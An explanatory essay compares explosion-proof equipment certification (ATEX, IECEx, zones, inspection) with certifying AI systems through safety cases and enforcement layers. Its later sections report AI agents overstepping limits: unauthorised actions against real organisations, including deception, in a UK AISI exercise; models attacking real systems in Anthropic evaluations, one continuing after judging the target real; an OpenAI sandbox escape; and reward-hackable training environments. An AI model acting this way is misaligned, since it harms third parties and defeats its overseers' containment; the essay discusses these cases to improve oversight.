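ATEX is the common name for two European Union directives. The product directive, 2014/34/EU, sets the safety requirements the transmitter must meet before anyone can sell it in the EU for use in explosive gas. The workplace directive, 1999/92/EC, requires employers to assess the risk of explosion, divide their sites into zones and choose suitable equipment for each.

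IECEx is an international certification system that checks products against the IEC's standards. It is not a law, and an IECEx certificate alone does not allow a manufacturer to sell in the EU. But IECEx and the EU system rely on nearly the same standards, so a manufacturer can usually use one set of tests for both.

| Stage | ATEX | IECEx |
|---|---|---|
| Design and samples | An independent "notified body" examines electrical equipment for zones 0 and 1; the manufacturer may assess its own equipment for zone 2 | An independent body certifies equipment for every zone |
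| Factory | A notified body oversees production for zones 0 and 1 | The certification body audits the factory |
| Zones and installation | The employer is responsible | Firms and workers can obtain certificates of competence |
| Repair | The employer is responsible | Workshops can obtain certificates |

Under both systems, the product certificate covers the transmitter as it leaves the factory. What happens to it afterwards is mainly the owner's responsibility.

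### From the first drawing to the certificate

The manufacturer sends drawings and samples to the certification body. An assessor works out how the circuit behaves under the required faults. A laboratory then tests what calculation can't settle, such as how hot a component gets or whether an unusual circuit ignites gas in the spark test.

Laboratories can disagree even about simple measurements. Krause and colleagues describe PTB's comparisons, which by 2021 involved 111 laboratories in 34 countries. In one programme, laboratories measured the internal resistance of AA battery cells, which limits the current a portable instrument's battery can deliver into a short circuit. Even when the laboratories repeated the measurements, five results were far enough from the average to trigger a warning, and a sixth led to a more serious "action signal".

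Some laboratories had used mechanical switches, which may have added resistance to the measurements and made cells seem safer than they were. A 1.5-volt cell with a resistance of 0.10 ohms can deliver 15 amperes, but a laboratory that measured 0.13 ohms would expect only 11.5 amperes and might pass a circuit that should fail.

Auditors also visit the factory, because the certificate is little use if the factory stops following the approved design. Suppose a resistor is out of stock and a purchasing manager orders a cheaper one with the same resistance but half the power rating. The transmitter would still work normally, but the resistor might fail in a way that the assessor had ruled out. A draft of ISO/IEC 80079-34, the quality standard for such factories, includes specific guidance on the components, circuit boards and protective coatings of intrinsically safe equipment.

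If the certificate number ends in X, the equipment is safe only under special conditions. The buyer has to read the certificate to find out what they are. For example, a plastic cover may build up static electricity, so workers must clean it only with a damp cloth. Rubbing it with a dry cloth could make a spark that the barrier can't prevent.

A dishonest seller can also forge a certificate, or copy a genuine one and change the gas group. IECEx publishes its certificates online, so a buyer can check the seller's copy against the published one. This check won't catch a counterfeit instrument sold under a genuine certificate number.

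### Reading the marking

The plate on the transmitter reads Ex ia IIC T4 Ga.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ex | The equipment meets standards for explosion protection |
| ia | It is intrinsically safe at the highest level of protection |
| IIC | It is suitable for the most easily ignited gases, including hydrogen |
| T4 | Its surface gets no hotter than 135 °C |
| Ga | Its overall protection is high enough for zone 0 |

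On equipment sold in the EU, the plate also carries the CE mark, the letters Ex in a hexagon and the code II 1 G. In the code, II means equipment for surface industry rather than mines, 1 means category 1 (zone 0), and G means gas.

The marking is valid only within the permitted range of surrounding temperatures, which is −20 to 40 °C unless the plate gives another range. Suppose the transmitter's hottest part reaches 118 °C when the surrounding air is at 40 °C. If the same transmitter were next to a furnace, where the air is at 60 °C, that part would reach about 138 °C and exceed the T4 limit.

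### What to certify when the model keeps changing

A certifier could examine an AI system's model, its enforcement layer or both. Certifying the model is difficult because it may change every few months. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many organisations use a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. These organisations can't freeze the configuration that an assessor approved.

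Developers have tried to make an assessment cover more than one model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. This avoids a new assessment for every minor update, but someone has to decide whether each new model still falls within that scope. That decision is hardest, and a new assessment matters most, when a model has unexpected abilities.

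Reviewers can instead tie their opinion to one version. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and committed to publishing an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinions. Certification bodies similarly list each safety-related drawing by revision number, and the manufacturer needs approval to change one.

The barrier suggests a better approach for harms that an enforcement layer can limit. Its certificate gives electrical limits without naming the instrument on the other side, so the owner can replace the instrument without having the barrier recertified. A certifier could likewise examine the software that makes a refund agent's payments and certify that it never pays out more than $20,000 a week, whatever requests it receives. The company could then change the model without having the payment software recertified.

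Such a certificate would need special conditions. One might be that the agent has no way to contact the clerk who tops up the account. Another might require new tests before the company connects a much stronger model.

This approach does not help with a model that gives medical advice, because no enforcement layer can cap the harm from a wrong answer. A certifier would have to examine how the model behaves and repeat at least part of the work whenever the model changed.

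### The structure of a safety case

Agents do many different jobs, so a certifier can't rely on one fixed set of requirements, as the assessor of a barrier can. The developer may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965. Clymer and colleagues proposed six steps for making a safety case for AI, illustrated here with the refund agent.

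1. Define the whole system and its use, including the agent, the payment software, the account and the staff.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as losing more than $50,000 in a week.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that the bank will not allow an overdraft.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
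6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The argument at steps 5 and 6 can take several forms. One is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Testers think of ways to cause the harm, then design safer "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do before it could cause the harm. They train the model on examples of people completing these tasks, in case it has abilities it does not normally show. If it still fails by a wide margin, the developer has good evidence of inability, provided the testers did not overlook an easier route to the harm.

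An isolation argument relies on restricting the AI to a few channels, so it allows the AI to be more capable. Clymer and colleagues rated isolation strong on practicality because a company could probably set it up within a year, without fundamental research. They also rated its maximum strength as strong because a developer can leave a wide margin between the AI's abilities and those it would need to get around the restrictions.

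Their low rating for scalability has a more surprising basis. They measured scalability mainly by how useful a system the argument could cover. To reach "moderate", the argument had to apply to AI that could automate at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the world's ten largest economies. They reasoned that an isolated AI could not do this, because most such work requires interacting with the world. (A heading in their appendix rates scalability "weak" and the text below it "moderate", but this reasoning supports "weak".)

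The rating is therefore largely a judgement about usefulness, the fifth premise of the argument for bounding AI systems. It does not mean that a sealed channel stops working when the model behind it becomes more capable. Clymer and colleagues separately worry that very capable AI might find ways around its restrictions that no human tester had considered. This is a serious problem for a complicated sandbox, but much less so for a channel that can carry only a number from 1 to 5.

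Half of a large economy's cognitive work is also a very high standard. An isolated system that only designed better batteries would be well worth building, even though it would fall far short of that standard.

### When a safety case is only paperwork

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming these documents "risk cases", so that their authors would look for ways the aircraft could fail instead of trying to show that it was safe.

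Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a risk case against each AI system, to be read alongside the developer's safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Their historical point is fair, but a risk case written by people with no stake in the product could still be useful, because a developer's own staff have an obvious reason to stop looking for flaws once the argument seems good enough.

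Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is more persuasive. They argue that AI safety cases mostly address whether to deploy a finished model, and amount to saying that the developer tested it and found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

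A safety case for an enforcement layer can avoid much of this criticism. Its main evidence would be design decisions, such as giving the agent a separate account, which the developer has to make before there is anything to deploy. But the separate account limits losses only as long as nobody connects it to the main one, so the case would still need updating throughout the system's life.

Clymer and colleagues agree that approval should not be permanent, and recommend that auditors keep checking whether the safety case holds and revoke the certificate if new evidence invalidates it. Lee and colleagues suggest a registry of approved safety cases, which oversight bodies could use to compare systems and trace changes. Like IECEx's online certificates, the registry might help a buyer discover that a certificate applies to an older version.

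### Putting equipment in the wrong zone

The transmitter's owner has to decide how often explosive gas will be present around it. As a rough guide, zone 0 has gas for more than 1,000 hours a year, zone 1 for 10 to 1,000 hours and zone 2 for less than 10. The certification body has no part in this decision, and a mistake can make properly certified equipment dangerous.

Suppose an owner installs a level ic instrument, the lowest level of protection, in an area that has gas for 2 hours a year. If inspectors visit every three years, a dangerous fault will go undetected for 18 months on average, and the faulty instrument will be in gas for about 3 hours of that time. If the owner adds a pump that leaks for 200 hours a year and nobody revises the zones, the faulty instrument would instead be in gas for about 300 hours.

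The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a comparable mistake in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models and gave them Internet access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive people. AISI found no evidence that these caused real harm.

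Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates may not apply elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve by permitted means, which AISI thinks encouraged the agents to look for other ways to solve it. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without this mistake.

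No agent in this case escaped from its sandbox or tried to. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats a control, as OpenAI's test agents did when they escaped through an unknown flaw. A stronger sandbox would have prevented only the containment failure.

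AISI had judged open Internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The comparison with zones is weaker here, because a new pressure transmitter does not change how often a pipe leaks, but a new model can make the same Internet connection more dangerous. Whoever decides what an agent can reach therefore has to reconsider when either the model or its surroundings change.

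AISI now requires staff to justify Internet access for each cyber evaluation instead of allowing it by default. It also concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### Checking the installation

An installer can make a circuit unsafe by changing the cable, even if the zone and transmitter are right. The control drawing shows which devices and cables may be connected. In the earlier example, the source permitted 107 nanofarads, and a sensor with 300 metres of cable had 65. If the plant moves the control room and extends the cable to 600 metres, the total rises to 125 nanofarads, which is over the limit. The pressure reading would not change, so only someone who checked the drawing would notice the problem.

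Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) lists the documents an employer should keep to show that an installation is safe, including the certificates, the calculations for intrinsically safe circuits, evidence that the installer met any X conditions, and checks on repaired or second-hand equipment. HSA also provides a statement for electrical inspectors to sign, in which they confirm that the equipment is marked as suitable for its zone, "as advised by" the person responsible for the electrical design. An inspector can therefore sign honestly even if the designer chose the wrong zone.

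An independent specialist might find such a mistake, but the British Safety Council says that companies commonly overlook this kind of review.

The Anthropic test machines that were supposed to be offline but weren't are a clear example of faulty installation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran some of its evaluations. Neither company checked the connection carefully enough to notice the error. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, the models had not escaped from their test environment.

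The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. The incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic searched. Testing the connection itself would have been far more reliable than reading 1,000 of those runs at random, which would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including even one of the six.

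Without a working limit, the outcome depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was probably attacking a real system. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real Internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic finds some hope in the newest model behaving best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

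A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to block Internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to tell the model not to use the Internet rather than claim that it has no connection. The new wording may improve the model's behaviour, but only the blocked connection could support a bound on the harm it can do.

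Some evaluations may still need Internet access, since a model that can't go online may be unable to show how well it does online tasks. When tests of unreleased models need a connection, Anthropic plans to work with the outside testers to determine whether it can reliably detect and stop runs in which a model exceeds its permitted actions. This limit would be reactive, so the model might do some harm before the run stopped.

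### Inspection and repair

Certified equipment deteriorates. The *Inspection Requirements Overview* from ATEXshop, which supplies such equipment, lists corrosion, damaged cables and well-meant but improper repairs as reasons for regular inspection. An HSA guide calls for a thorough first inspection, followed by regular inspection and testing. The IEC's inspection standard, 60079-17, states that the interval between inspections should not exceed three years without expert advice. A visual inspection can find a missing bolt, a close inspection with tools can find a loose one, and a detailed inspection involves opening the equipment.

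Owners do not always keep up with this work. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. According to the US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation report, an audit that month had found that the rig lacked a proper system for tracking its electrical equipment in hazardous areas, and that some of the equipment was severely corroded. Nobody could have relied on the corroded equipment not to ignite gas, though these findings do not show that it caused the explosion.

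A careless repair can be worse than corrosion. If a barrier's fuse keeps blowing, a technician might replace it with one rated for a higher current. The barrier would work again, but its diodes could overheat and fail before the fuse melted. Manufacturers often seal the fuse inside the barrier so that the technician has to replace the whole device.

Engineers make similar repairs to software. If an agent keeps reaching its spending limit during a busy sale, someone may raise the limit for the afternoon and forget to lower it. Sealing the software completely would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful corrections. The company could instead require a second person to approve the change and have the old limit return automatically at midnight.

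Inspecting software can be much cheaper than inspecting a refinery. If a program checks every hour that a machine is still offline, a fault that arises at a random time will go undetected for 30 minutes on average, compared with 18 months if inspectors visit every three years. But the program finds only the faults it looks for. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search, and it remained undiscovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

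Anthropic's checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards for success, suggest how common faults can be. In spring 2026, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, so it stopped all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, configuration errors and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each one needed a new certification before the company used it again.

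Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The faults mostly affected what models learn rather than what they can reach, so the 10 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many enforcement layers are faulty. But it suggests that a company should not assume its software matches the design just because the design was sound.

### What the EU AI Act requires in explosive atmospheres

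The EU's AI Act connects the two fields by listing the ATEX product directive among the existing product laws in its Annex I. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is "high-risk" if it is a product covered by the directive, or a safety component of one, and the directive requires an independent body to assess that product.

For example, some electric motors have a case filled with pressurised clean air, which keeps explosive gas out. An AI system that decided whether the pressure was high enough to keep the motor running would be a safety component. The system would be high-risk in a motor for zone 1, because a notified body has to examine the motor. For a zone 2 motor, the manufacturer may be able to do the assessment itself, in which case the system would not be high-risk under this rule.

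The pressure transmitter is a harder case. An AI model inside it would play no part in preventing sparks, because the circuit can't ignite gas whatever the software does. But the Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, and a false pressure reading could do that.

The manufacturer of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure enough. The notified body checks these requirements as part of its ordinary ATEX assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate certificate for the AI.

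These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. Those in products covered by Annex I, including ATEX equipment, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act required.

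The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in use, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A manufacturer can meet this rule fairly easily if it stores a fixed version of a model inside the motor's controller. It would be much harder to comply if the controller sent its readings to a model that another company runs and updates without notice.
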